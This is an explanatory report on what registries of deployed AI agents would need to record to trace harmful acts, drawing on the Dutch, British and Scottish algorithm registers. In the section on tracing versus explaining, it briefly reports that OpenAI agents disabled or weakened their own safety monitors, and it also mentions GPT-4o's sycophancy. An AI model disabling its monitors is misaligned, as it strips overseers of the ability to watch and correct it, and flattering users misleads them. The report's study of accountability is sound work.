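# What registries of deployed AI agents would need to record for incident tracing

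## What it takes to trace a harmful act to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through software tools, such as sending mail, changing files or making payments, with limited human direction. In most agents the model is a language model, and the software around it turns some of the text it writes into actions. When an agent does harm, someone has to find out which model acted, who deployed it and how they had set it up. One proposed aid is an agent registry, a list of deployed agents that an authority would keep for this purpose. Estonia's government has proposed an "agent code" that links an agent to a person in a shared register, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need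 protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds by email. A customer writes that a parcel never came. The agent reads the message, finds the order in the shop's database, looks up the parcel on the courier's tracking page, sends the money back through a payment service and writes a reply. One outside company trained the model and another built the refund product around it, and both are developers. The shop is the deployer because it puts the agent to use under its own authority. The support manager who tells the agent each morning to clear the queue is its user. In a smaller shop, the owner might be both deployer and user.

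One night a courier's web page is slow, and an AI agent repeats every request that fails. By morning the flood of requests has taken the page down for everybody. The courier delivers for thousands of shops, and its server records show only a great many requests from addresses that belong to a cloud company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service. The paper argues that the victim and the company hosting the model each hold half of the evidence. The victim has records of the requests but can't tell who is responsible for them. The hosting company has detailed logs tied to a customer account, but no efficient way to find the right session from an outside complaint. The paper concedes that the same problem arises with human attackers. Agents make it more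 pressing because they act at machine speed and can do harm that nobody intended.

The literature uses "deployer" for two different parties. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users, as Microsoft does when it puts OpenAI's models into its own products. The definitions published with the EU AI Act's *Recital 131* use it for whoever uses the system under their own authority, which in the example is the shop. (The "provider" in EU law is roughly the developer.) The EU sense suits tracing better, because the shop decides whether the agent runs. But the EU definition excludes personal, non-professional use, and a private person's agent can also take down a tracking page, so for tracing the word has to cover private people too.

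### Tracing, explaining and blaming

Tracing a harmful act to an AI agent means identifying the exact version of the model that acted, who deployed the agent, and how the agent was configured at the time. The configuration is everything besides the model that shapes what the agent does: its instructions, tools, permissions, memory and surrounding software.

The courier mainly needs to know the deployer, who can stop the flood, but a regulator who wonders whether other shops' agents will do the same needs to know the model and the configuration. A product name doesn't identify either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two chatbot failures from the spring of 2025: GPT-4o became sycophantic after OpenAI updated the model, and xAI's Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations after somebody changed its instructions. Both products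 kept their names. In ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, Estonia's prime minister said the aim there was to make clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights". That covers the deployer and part of the configuration, but not the model.

A complete trace may not explain why the agent acted. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its own agents had disabled or weakened their safety monitoring. It knew the models, the dates and the deployer but still had no satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Explaining an act takes much more information than tracing it. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into flaws in how developers built the system, circumstances of the particular task (a tool that was down, a malicious web page) and errors in how the agent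 processed the information it had. Testing such hypotheses can require training details, reasoning traces and sometimes direct access to the model. The trace is still needed first, because an investigator who wants to re-run the incident must know the exact version to run.

Tracing a harmful act to an agent only partly settles who is legally liable. The shop and the refund product's developer could agree on every fact about that night and still dispute whose fault the endless retrying was. A court could also hold the shop liable without learning the model's version number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across several organisations, suggests assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. This would make tracing less important for deciding who pays, but the courier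 would still need it to learn which of several thousand shops to call.

### Entry, identifier and activity log

Writing about agent registries often confuses three kinds of record. A registry entry describes the agent's model, deployer and configuration. An identifier is a unique value, attached to the agent or to something it sends, that points to the entry. An activity log is the time-stamped record of what one running copy of the agent received, did and returned. For a car, the entry corresponds to the file at the licensing office, the identifier to the number plate, and the log to the dashboard camera's recording.

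Chan and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, calling the descriptive record an "agent card". In their example, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to the agent card, find the deployer listed there, and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Without the identifier, the regulator can't connect the transactions to any agent on its list. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for managing machine identities, links the records more tightly. It cryptographically binds each agent's identifier to the agent's model version and configuration, lists the identifier in a registry, and includes it in every log entry.

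The shop may run twenty copies of its refund agent at the same time. Each copy is an instance, with its own task and history, and perhaps only one of them flooded the courier. An identifier for only the product or the model cannot distinguish that copy from the other nineteen, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for an identifier for each instance. Instances with the same setup can still share one registry entry, provided they can be distinguished in the log.

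*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022. It lists incidents rather than deployed agents, so nobody could use it to look up the agent behind a new incident.

### Four conditions and their product

For the courier to get from its server records to a full answer by way of a registry, four things have to be true.

The shop's agent must have an entry in the registry, and the courier must be able to link the requests to that entry. In practice, this means the requests carried an identifier that nobody had stripped or forged. Various identifiers of this kind have been proposed. The link can also break when agents pass work to one another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service. The log contains the second agent's call but no trace of the first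 agent.

The entry must also have been correct when the act happened. If the shop moved to a new model version on Monday but didn't update its entry until Friday, an investigator who relies on Wednesday's entry will attribute that day's flood to the old version. If the registry overwrites old entries, Friday's update will lead an investigator to attribute the previous week's acts to the new version. The registry therefore has to keep its old entries as well as the current one.

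Finally, the logs must still exist when somebody asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A courier that needs six weeks to work out what caused an incident would ask for the logs after the 30 days had passed. The logs are also not all in one place. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the relevant material, such as the context that users supply, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

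The chance of a full trace is the product of four probabilities, each one conditional on the conditions before it:

P(trace) = P(entry) × P(link, given entry) × P(correct, given entry and link) × P(logs, given all three)

No one has measured these quantities for AI agents. The figures below are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Condition | Invented probability, given the rows above | Acts still traceable, out of 1,000 |
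|---|---|---|
| The agent has an entry | 0.6 | 600 |
| The act can be linked to the entry | 0.7 | 420 |
| The entry was correct at the time | 0.87 | 365 |
| The logs survive | 0.9 | 329 |

The result is about 0.33, so two thirds of the traces fail even though none of the four figures looks disastrous on its own. A trace needs every condition to hold, so adding requirements makes it less likely to succeed. Safety engineers usually work with the reverse situation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes "defence-in-depth", where developers stack several safeguards so that harm can be prevented even if one layer fails. Four independent safeguards that worked with the probabilities in the table would all fail only about once in 600 times.

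Registration, the first factor, also limits the share of harmful acts that can be traced. Even with perfect identifiers, perfect entries and permanent logs, the hypothetical registry would trace only 60 percent of them. Universal registration alone would raise the share traced from 33 to 55 percent, while perfect log retention alone would raise it to 37 percent.

Any estimate of how often harmful acts can be traced has to use conditional probabilities, because the conditions for tracing tend to hold or fail together. For example, a deployer that registers its agent is also more likely to keep its logs. Suppose half of all harmful acts come from careful deployers, who meet each of two conditions 95 percent of the time, and half from careless ones, who meet each 25 percent of the time. Each condition then holds in 60 percent of cases overall, and multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 gives 0.36. But if the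 conditions are independent within each group, both hold in about 48 percent of cases.

The other caution is that registry coverage could overstate the first factor. That factor is a share of harmful acts, but registries can at best measure coverage, the share of systems in use that have an entry. If fraudsters stay out, a registry with 90 percent coverage could still miss most fraud.

An act can still be traced when a registry trace fails. Chocron and colleagues argue that existing methods, such as platform records, financial trails and court orders, are sufficient for individual incidents, but that they limit how many incidents can be handled because each needs its own investigation across several organisations. A partial registry trace also helps. If only the logs are missing, the courier still learns which shop to call. The product therefore measures how often a registry would give a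 complete answer without such an investigation, and the case for building a registry depends on there being too many incidents to investigate by hand.

### Why registers built for citizens still count as evidence

The closest things to an agent registry today are the public registers in which governments list the algorithms and AI systems they use. Governments set these up for purposes other than tracing incidents. In *Public AI Registers*, the white paper behind the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) call such a register "a window into" a government's AI systems and hope it will encourage democratic participation. The Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* lists seven goals for the national register, including trust in government, accountability and demystifying algorithms, but not investigating incidents. The Government Digital Service's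 *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) justifies the British register as a way to build public trust and share innovation. In March 2026 the agency evaluated how well its records increased public understanding and trust, according to its progress page, *Working in the open*.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is a partial exception. Under the EU AI Act, it is meant to help the authorities in their work and to inform the public. *Annex VIII* of the Act, which sets out what entries must contain, requires developers to give a reference "allowing the identification and traceability of the AI system". That reference identifies a product, not the copy that a particular shop was running on a particular night. *Article 12* separately requires high-risk systems to have automatic logging built in, but this applies only from December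 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest.

Transparency and tracing make different demands on a register. A clear account of how the city checks parking permits is useful to a resident even if nine other systems are missing from the list, but a register is no use to an investigator if it omits the agent in question. The investigator also needs a version number as well as the plain-language description a resident wants, and has to find the entry starting from an act, while the resident starts from the entry itself. A logo could serve as a simple identifier for finding the entry. An early criticism of the Dutch register, reported by Computer Weekly, was that people had to look for an algorithm there, when ideally a logo on the page where the government used it would lead them to the entry.

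It would therefore be unfair to fault these registers for failing at tracing, but they do bear on two of the four conditions. Whatever a register is for, someone in each organisation has to find out which systems the organisation uses, write the entries and correct them when the systems change. This should be comparatively easy for public bodies, because a government has a list of its own departments, few of them have a fraudster's reasons to hide, and a permit-checking algorithm probably changes less often than the instructions of a shop's refund agent. If coverage is poor and entries go out of date even in public registers, a registry of private agents is likely to do worse unless it differs in some other way.

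Registration has often been voluntary for public bodies, and the Dutch government describes its register as incomplete and not yet mandatory. An agent registry could have stronger incentives behind it. Chan and colleagues point out that a service provider may refuse requests from agents whose identifiers lack certain guarantees. A shop whose agent could not issue refunds without a registry entry would have reason to register it promptly. The public registers have never operated under that kind of pressure. They also don't attach identifiers to individual acts or hold activity logs, so evidence on linking acts to agents and on whether logs survive has to come from elsewhere.

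## How much of what governments use is in the public registers

Coverage, the share of systems in use that have a register entry, is hard to measure because the number of systems in use is usually unknown, often even to the organisations that run them. For the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025, *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*) asked the ten largest Dutch cities for documents about their most intrusive algorithms, and many of the cities had trouble working out which ones they were using.

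The count of entries should also exclude systems that are not in use. Those ten cities had 193 entries in the Dutch national register, but 27 described retired systems and 17 described systems still in development, which leaves 149 in use. An investigator of an old incident may need the retired entries, but counting them overstates coverage.

### Estimating the number of systems in use

Estimating a register's coverage requires a second list of systems, compiled without relying on the register. The share of that list that also appears in the register estimates the coverage. Suppose a city has 40 systems in its register, and a journalist finds 20 systems in use there, 5 of which are in the register. Coverage is then about 25 percent, and the city probably uses about 160 systems (40 divided by 0.25). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting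 the marked fish in the next.

The method assumes that registered and unregistered systems are equally likely to appear on the second list, which is doubtful here. Journalists look for systems that an organisation would rather not discuss, so their lists probably make coverage look worse than it is. A questionnaire probably makes coverage look better than it is, because a team that forgot to register a system may also forget to report it.

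Auditors are best placed to draw up the second list, since they can usually demand access to an organisation's files. Outsiders have to use information requests. The Dutch open-government act obliges public bodies to release existing documents but not to write new ones, so nobody can use it to obtain a list of algorithms from a city that has never made one. Bagchi asked instead for the impact assessments that privacy law requires for fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms when the risk to people is likely to be high.

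Four cities sent usable documents in time, covering eleven algorithms. The Hague and Breda had sent nothing after more than six months. Rotterdam didn't reply, but published some documents without comment seven months after the request. Eindhoven said the request was too large and that only one employee knew the algorithms. A month later, it said it had no algorithms of that kind. Tilburg used algorithms that the request covered, but had no impact assessments. None of its thirteen register entries was for profiling or fraud detection, which implies that at least some of its most sensitive systems were missing from the register.

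Press investigations have found similar gaps. In 2024 the Dutch outlet Follow the Money reported that Breda had used dragnet methods to look for fraud and organised crime in poor neighbourhoods. The resulting home visits were intrusive, and the city knew it lacked a legal basis. When Bagchi checked the national register, Breda had no entries. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which relays reporting by de Volkskrant, the national benefits agency has used an unregistered algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. The Netherlands Court of Audit criticised the algorithm in May 2025, but it was still in use and unregistered in December 2026.

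Civil-society groups can collect such findings into a standing list. In Britain the Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a list of automated tools in government, separate from the official register. Such a list can prove that a register has gaps, but the charity can't find systems that left no public trace, so its list can't show that a register is complete.

Another, easier check is to pick a system that nearly every organisation uses and see who has registered it. Bagchi notes that almost all Dutch municipalities use algorithms for parking enforcement and automatic face recognition for passport checks, yet only some have registered them. Each municipality decides for itself whether a system is risky enough to need an entry, and their decisions differ.

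### Growth of the Dutch register

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their city registers at the same time in 2020. The Dutch national register followed in December 2022 with 109 entries, according to Gemeente.nu's *meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*, and had 291 by mid-February 2024. A later government letter dates the launch to early 2022. When the register had 123 entries, the government told the lower house of parliament that it would meet its purpose only once it contained all relevant algorithms.

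The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 675 entries on 1 January 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Participation also widened. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms, reported that more than half of municipalities and more than three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered no algorithms (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve*, 2025).

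For municipalities, that finding is now out of date. In June 2026, 194 of the 342 had at least one entry. The 148 without entries include Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Participation varies much more among other public bodies. Of the 12 provinces, 11 had entries, but only 6 of the 25 safety regions (which run the fire services) and 2 of the 25 regional health services did.

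Participation is a poor measure of coverage, however, because a government needs only one entry to count. Schiermonnikoog, an island with fewer than a thousand inhabitants, has one entry, and so does the city of 's-Hertogenbosch. That might be the full list for the island, but it is unlikely to be for the city.

The ten largest cities show how quickly the numbers can change. The first two columns of figures below come from Bagchi's study and the last comes from the dashboard.

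| City | Entries in 2025 | Of these, in use | Entries in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 46 | 69 |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 17 | 28 |
| The Hague | 37 | 26 | 43 |
| Utrecht | 41 | 34 | 45 |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Groningen | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Tilburg | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Almere | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Breda | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Almere went from one entry to fifteen in less than a year. The city seems more likely to have been registering algorithms it already used than to have adopted fourteen new ones in that time. If so, its coverage in 2025 was very low. Nijmegen told its council in May 2024 that it would join the register, but well over a year later it still had no entries.

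Rotterdam is the only city in the table with an independent count for comparison. Its municipal auditor identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms. The city's register had 18 entries in 2025, so it covered at most 30 percent of those algorithms. With 28 entries, the maximum rises to 47 percent, if the auditor's count still holds. The true figures are probably lower, since some entries may describe simpler systems that the auditor didn't count.

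Amsterdam's 69 entries are the most of any municipality, and the data protection authority names the city as a leader in registration. But Bagchi also describes Amsterdam as the Dutch leader in using algorithms, so even a long list could omit many of them. Amsterdam responded to Bagchi's information request by offering material on relevant algorithms that the request hadn't covered, which it could do only if somebody there knew about them. This is indirect evidence of good coverage, but it doesn't show what percentage of the city's algorithms are registered.

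### National estimates of 2 and 5 percent

The best-known national estimate comes from *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by Open State, a Dutch group that campaigns for government transparency. It covers "impactful" algorithms, which directly affect residents, for example by helping to decide on a benefit or a parking fine. The developers of a Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms guessed that the average public body has ten of these. Open State multiplied this by 1,600 public bodies to get 16,000. In December 2024 the register contained 286 entries in the impactful category, just under 2 percent of that estimate.

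The same calculation with the figures for June 2026 (653 impactful algorithms and 41 high-risk AI systems) gives a little over 4 percent.

The weak point in Open State's estimate is its assumption, based on expert guesses, that every ministry has ten impactful algorithms. The prime minister's ministry found only one in its 2024 inventory and registered it, according to its letter to the Tweede Kamer. This ministry runs few public services, so it's a poor guide to the others, and the same experts expected 20 to 30 at the agencies that carry out policy. Still, an average based on expert guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Open State's total also includes systems in development, which don't belong in a measure of coverage.

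The conclusion that coverage is low would still hold if the error were much larger than that. The 694 impactful and high-risk entries would make up half of all such systems only if the 1,600 public bodies had fewer than 1,400 between them, or less than one each on average. Rotterdam alone had at least 60 that its auditor considered advanced and possibly risky. According to Open State, the Court of Audit also found in 2024 that only 5 percent of systems were in the register.

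An agent registry with coverage this low would be of little use for tracing incidents. In the invented courier example, cutting registration from 60 to 5 percent and changing nothing else would reduce the number of traceable acts from 329 to 27 in 1,000.

### The Dutch debate on compulsion

The Dutch government once intended to make registration a legal duty, at least for high-risk algorithms, and announced this in an early letter to the Tweede Kamer. Parliament later passed a motion that every new high-risk algorithm in national government must go into the register, Computable reported. The health ministry told the Tweede Kamer that the ministries had agreed in 2023 to have the register up to date in 2025, with at least their high-risk algorithms in it. None of these steps created a law with a penalty.

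In January 2025 members of parliament asked the government to reconsider a legal duty to register algorithms. The state secretary replied in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025) that a duty was not appropriate, at least not yet. The reasons given were that the register was growing, public bodies were becoming more aware of the issue, and the EU AI Act had made it clearer which systems count as risky. The main argument was that complete and correct registration depends on solid oversight. The government therefore preferred to turn its existing guidance, the Algorithm Framework, into standards that auditors could check. Local councils and other elected bodies would then hold executives to account for the results, and national supervisors would build on that.

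This argument is reasonable, because a legal duty that nobody checks might add little, and an auditor who examines how an organisation manages its algorithms may well find unregistered ones. But two months earlier, the data protection authority had declared the pioneering phase over and called for compulsory registration in government. Bagchi also supported compulsory registration in November 2025, partly because Breda's empty page gave residents, journalists and supervisors a false picture of what the city was doing.

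The government also ordered two audits from its own internal auditor, both published in October 2026. They are awkward for its argument that the Algorithm Framework would make a legal duty unnecessary, because the framework existed mostly on paper. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that six of the eight national bodies in the first audit had been largely unfamiliar with the framework beforehand. Staff who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex.

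The second audit examined 37 register entries from ten national bodies and found many entries incomplete. It can't provide a coverage rate because it looked only at what organisations had already registered. But it found one reason why systems are missing from the registers. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms bought from a supplier, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it.

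This may be the most relevant finding in the Dutch evidence for an agent registry. The refund shop bought its agent from an outside company, as many deployers will. If the shop and the supplier each assume that the other has registered the agent, it will have no entry.

### Whether a mandate raises coverage

Britain, unlike the Netherlands, has made registration compulsory for central government. It announced the requirement in February 2024 and published the policy defining its scope that December, so accounts differ on when the duty began. The register held 33 records in January 2025 and 125 by April 2026.

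An answer to Parliament in November 2025 gave the number as "over 36", which is hard to reconcile with those totals. If that figure covered the whole register, almost all the growth came in the following five months. It may instead have covered only some of the records or been out of date.

The slow first year suggests that announcing a duty achieves little until departments know which systems it covers. The later growth is consistent with the duty working but doesn't prove it. Over the same fifteen months, the voluntary Dutch register grew from 675 entries to 1,421, while the British one added 92. The comparison is unfair to Britain because the Dutch register includes hundreds of municipalities and many simple algorithms. Still, it shows that a register can grow quickly with or without a mandate, and that growth alone doesn't reveal what share of the systems in use are registered.

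British departments have reportedly met their publication target for 2025. Such a target can include only the systems that departments had identified and judged to be within the rules. A department could therefore meet it in full and still leave many systems out of the register because it overlooked them or wrongly considered them exempt.

The Dutch economic affairs ministry set a target with a similar weakness. According to its letter to the Tweede Kamer, each of its organisations had to finish an inventory, publish all its high-risk systems and publish at least one impactful algorithm, if it had any, by the end of 2025. An organisation with thirty impactful algorithms could meet the last requirement by registering one. The ministry did plan to complete the rest by March 2026.

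Such deadlines may have had some effect. The Dutch ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, and the national register gained about 63 entries a month from September to December, compared with 27 a month from January to May 2026. But few of the extra entries can have been high-risk systems, because the number of high-risk systems in the register rose only from 25 in December 2024 to 41 in June 2026. The deadline may have led organisations to clear a wider backlog, or municipalities may have happened to be busy with their entries that autumn, and the monthly totals are not enough to tell which.

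Scotland's register opened in March 2023, and the government announced a mandate in 2024. Comparing coverage before and after could provide a cleaner test, but it would require counting the systems in use at both times, not just the register entries. The evidence from Helsinki is also too thin to support an estimate of coverage.

It remains unproven that a mandate by itself raises coverage. A legal duty can push an organisation to publish systems it knows it runs but would rather keep off the register, as was apparently the case with Breda. It can't do much about an organisation that has lost track of its systems, unless it also requires an inventory. Even voluntary registration sometimes leads an organisation to take stock of what it runs. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), staff of the Dutch consumer and markets authority credit the register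 with helping them see which algorithms their organisation uses.

Taking stock in this way requires time and people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes that smaller organisations more often lag behind on transparency because they have little capacity left to manage AI once they have started using it. A city with a data protection officer and a legal department has more of that capacity than a shop whose owner set up a refund agent.

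## What register entries record and who reads them

Once an investigator has found the entry for a harmful system, how much the entry helps depends on what the organisation wrote there. The Dutch and British registers both use a template with a fixed list of fields, but neither template covers everything that tracing requires.

### Fields in the Dutch and British templates

The Dutch template has 32 fields, according to the interior ministry's guide to filling it in, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024). The British guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers more technical detail, including a separate section for each model inside a system. The table compares the fields that matter most for tracing.

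| Detail | Dutch template | British template |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Name | Name, identifier and role |
| Model name | No field | Yes, for each model |
| Exact model version | No field | Yes, for each model |
| Date of last change to the system | No field | No field |
| Tools and permissions | No field | No field |
| Contact | Email address or web page, compulsory | Email address, preferably a team's |
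| Unique reference for the entry | Optional, never shown to the public | No field |

The Government Digital Service revised the British template in May 2025, partly to suit language models and off-the-shelf products. It kept the fields for a model's name and version.

An entry can still contain information that the template has no field for. The Dutch template allows up to 5,000 characters to explain how the algorithm works, and a careful city could name the model and its version there. But not every organisation would, so nobody could reliably search the register for every system that runs on a given model. That search matters when a developer discovers a fault in one version and wants to know who is still running it.

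The supplier field raises a similar problem. A Dutch city that bought a product like the refund agent would enter the company that sold it, and the company that trained the underlying model might not appear anywhere. Under the British guidance, a public body whose supplier bought the model from another firm should ideally explain which company is responsible for which part.

Both templates are weak on dates. The Dutch template has fields for the months when an organisation started and stopped using the algorithm, but the system could switch models several times in between without any date in the entry changing. The British template has fields for the system's phase, such as pilot or production, and for how the organisation maintains it.

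The Dutch Algorithm Register's website has an archive that updates daily, according to the register's *Release notes* (2024), so an investigator should be able to look up an entry as it stood on the day of an incident. If the organisation was late in updating the entry, the archived version may be out of date.

The Dutch register has also moved away from unique references. An organisation can enter its own internal number for an algorithm, but the website never displays it, and the ministry dropped a separate national number when it finalised the template. A victim reporting a harmful act therefore has no official number to quote.

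Neither template has a field for tools and permissions, which is understandable. A model that ranks parking permit applications has no permissions worth listing, because an official or another program acts on its output. An agent takes actions itself, so an investigator would need to know what it was able to do.

### Two British chatbots

The Department for Business and Trade runs a chatbot for people who log in to business.gov.uk. The chatbot uses a language model and can trigger at least one kind of action, so its register entry, *DBT AI chatbot*, is a good test case.

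The deployer is easier to identify than the model. Under "model name" the department wrote "At the time of release this is GPT-5". Under "model version", where the template calls for the exact version, it repeated "GPT-5", perhaps because it had nothing more precise to give. The department gets the model through Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building chatbots, and says that its team will monitor changes made by the model's developer or the platform. Developers can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so somebody investigating this chatbot a few months after release couldn't assume that "GPT-5" still meant the same model.

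The entry is more informative about the configuration. The chatbot bases its answers on specified public pages of two government websites, and in some conversations it returns text that people wrote in advance. The platform can also send requests to business.gov.uk that lock out or ban a user. If the chatbot wrongly banned a business owner, an investigator could learn from the entry that the software was able to do this. But the department disclosed this ability in a free-text description, so another department could leave it out and still complete every field.

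GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services, illustrates the problem with dates. According to its entry, *DSIT GOV.UK Chat*, Anthropic supplies the language model, which runs in the government's own Amazon cloud account. The public page *About GOV.UK Chat* describes the model as the one used by Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude has run on many models, so this description identifies the developer but not the specific model.

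Before it used Claude, the chatbot ran on the same technology as ChatGPT, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The software around the model changed too. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a move from a July 2023 prototype, built with the open-source framework LangChain, to an application written in Ruby. One product name therefore covers models from two developers and at least two sets of surrounding software. If somebody complained about an answer from an early trial, an investigator who relied on the current entry would blame the wrong company's model. The chatbot team's public account of the changes would help correct the mistake, but the investigator would have to know to look for it outside the register.

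### Empty fields and wrong answers

In *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Janssen (2023) used software to check the register's published data and found that organisations had left about 55 percent of all fields empty. The supplier field was among the worst, at 98 percent. The thesis gives the register's size as about 160 algorithms, but its percentages fit a total of 117, which would mean that only two entries named a supplier. Some of the blanks may have been legitimate, since a city that built its own algorithm has no supplier to name. The ministry now asks such organisations to write "developed internally", which removes the ambiguity.

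The thesis also reports that organisations had correctly filled in only about 15 percent of typed fields, which are fields whose format a computer can check. The share was 10 percent for dates, 9 percent for web addresses, 22 percent for email addresses and 24 percent for the type of algorithm.

These figures seem to count empty fields as incorrect. About 13 of the 117 entries had anything in the web address field, and 10 had a correct address. If both figures describe the same field, roughly three quarters of the supplied addresses were correct. The 15 percent therefore mostly reflects empty fields and doesn't imply an error rate of 85 percent.

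The thesis is a poor guide to the register today because much has changed since 2023. The online form now flags fields that still need attention, and an organisation can't publish an entry without a name, a short description, the organisation, the status, a contact and a risk category. The supplier field can still be blank, though the website then shows readers that it wasn't filled in. The final template became compulsory for new entries in February 2024. The register has grown about fivefold since then, so roughly four fifths or more of the current entries date from after the change.

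However, newer evidence, including the government's own 2026 audit, suggests that entries remain thin. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority found a fundamental rights assessment for only 5 percent of entries. Many simple algorithms don't need one, and in June 2026 just over half of the entries were in the Algorithm Register's lowest category, "other algorithms". But even if the mix was similar in 2025 and every assessment belonged to an entry in the two higher categories, only about one in ten of those entries would have had one.

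A missing rights assessment suggests that organisations tend to fill in what the form requires and skip much of the rest, so a registry that needs the model version would probably have to refuse entries without it. The missing assessment itself wouldn't stop anyone from tracing an incident.

Automatic checks also have limits. A check for empty fields would pass the GPT-5 entry. Janssen found an entry in which the national register of residents was described as unused in one field and as used in the next. Software can be built to catch such contradictions, but it can't determine whether an official really reviews each decision or whether a correctly formatted version number is out of date.

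Some Dutch organisations now start from a description written by their supplier. The register introduced nine such templates in February 2024 and later added more. They should reduce the number of blank fields and may help with products that buyers forget to register. But the supplier describes the product as sold, so two cities that use different settings could publish nearly identical entries. Someone investigating an agent would want to compare those settings.

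### What British departments may leave out

British departments don't have to publish everything the template asks for. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) takes its exemptions from freedom-of-information law. Under the policy, a department should imagine that somebody has requested the complete record, then publish what it would release and remove or blur what it would redact. If it would refuse even to confirm that the system exists, it should publish nothing, though the government expects this to be rare.

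Security is one of the main reasons departments leave information out. A detailed account of a fraud check could help fraudsters avoid it, and technical details could help an attacker. Departments usually respond by giving less detail, for example by summarising how a system works without describing its architecture. When a department withholds a whole field, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" there with a reason, such as national security, so that readers can see something is missing. When an answer is merely vague, readers can't easily tell whether the department left out detail for security or didn't bother to provide it.

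The policy is more reluctant to exempt commercial secrets, warning that too broad an exemption would defeat the purpose of the register. It says that companies selling to public bodies should accept this openness, and that public bodies should make that clear when they invite bids. This seems right, but it may be hard to enforce for agents, because the instructions a supplier writes for its agent are a central part of the configuration, and the supplier could regard them as the most valuable part of the product.

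These exemptions harm public understanding more than tracing. The British guidance strongly recommends that a body that can't publish a record still complete one and keep it. If the body has done so, an investigator with the power to demand documents could use that record.

### The Scottish information requests

Freedom-of-information law also lets public bodies refuse requests that would cost too much to answer. Under the British policy, this exemption does not justify an incomplete register, because each system needs only one record. In principle, a register should make such refusals unnecessary, since the organisation has already collected the information.

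In September 2025, somebody asked the Scottish Government for a list of the AI tools it was using or testing, including each tool's purpose and the departments that used it. In its reply of 3 October, the Scottish Government (2026) refused. It estimated that finding the information would cost more than the legal limit of £600, because the information was spread across departments and "not held centrally". It gave the same reason for withholding details of contracts, risk assessments and evaluations, and suggested narrowing the request to one part of the government. Its reply didn't mention the Scottish AI Register, although the government had already announced a mandate for it.

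A second request, in November, asked for the government's AI suppliers, including costs, contract lengths and the person responsible at each company, and separately for a list of the systems in use. The Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026) contains the answer of 22 December. The government again refused the supplier details on cost grounds, explaining that it files documents by subject and not by the name of the organisation it deals with. For the systems in use, it pointed to the AI Register. It said that ministers had mandated the register's use and that there was no other central register.

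The government said in October that it had no central list and in December that it had one. The officials who wrote the first reply may not have known about the register, may not have thought of it, or may have considered it too incomplete to serve as an answer. The register's scope could also explain the difference. According to the December reply, organisations must record AI use that is not "centrally delivered" or is still under development. A service that the government provides to all its departments might therefore not need an entry, in which case the register wouldn't be a full list even if every organisation complied. The two replies aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

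Each explanation would be a problem for an investigator, because government staff who overlook their own register won't check it first after an incident, and those who don't trust it will keep looking elsewhere after consulting it.

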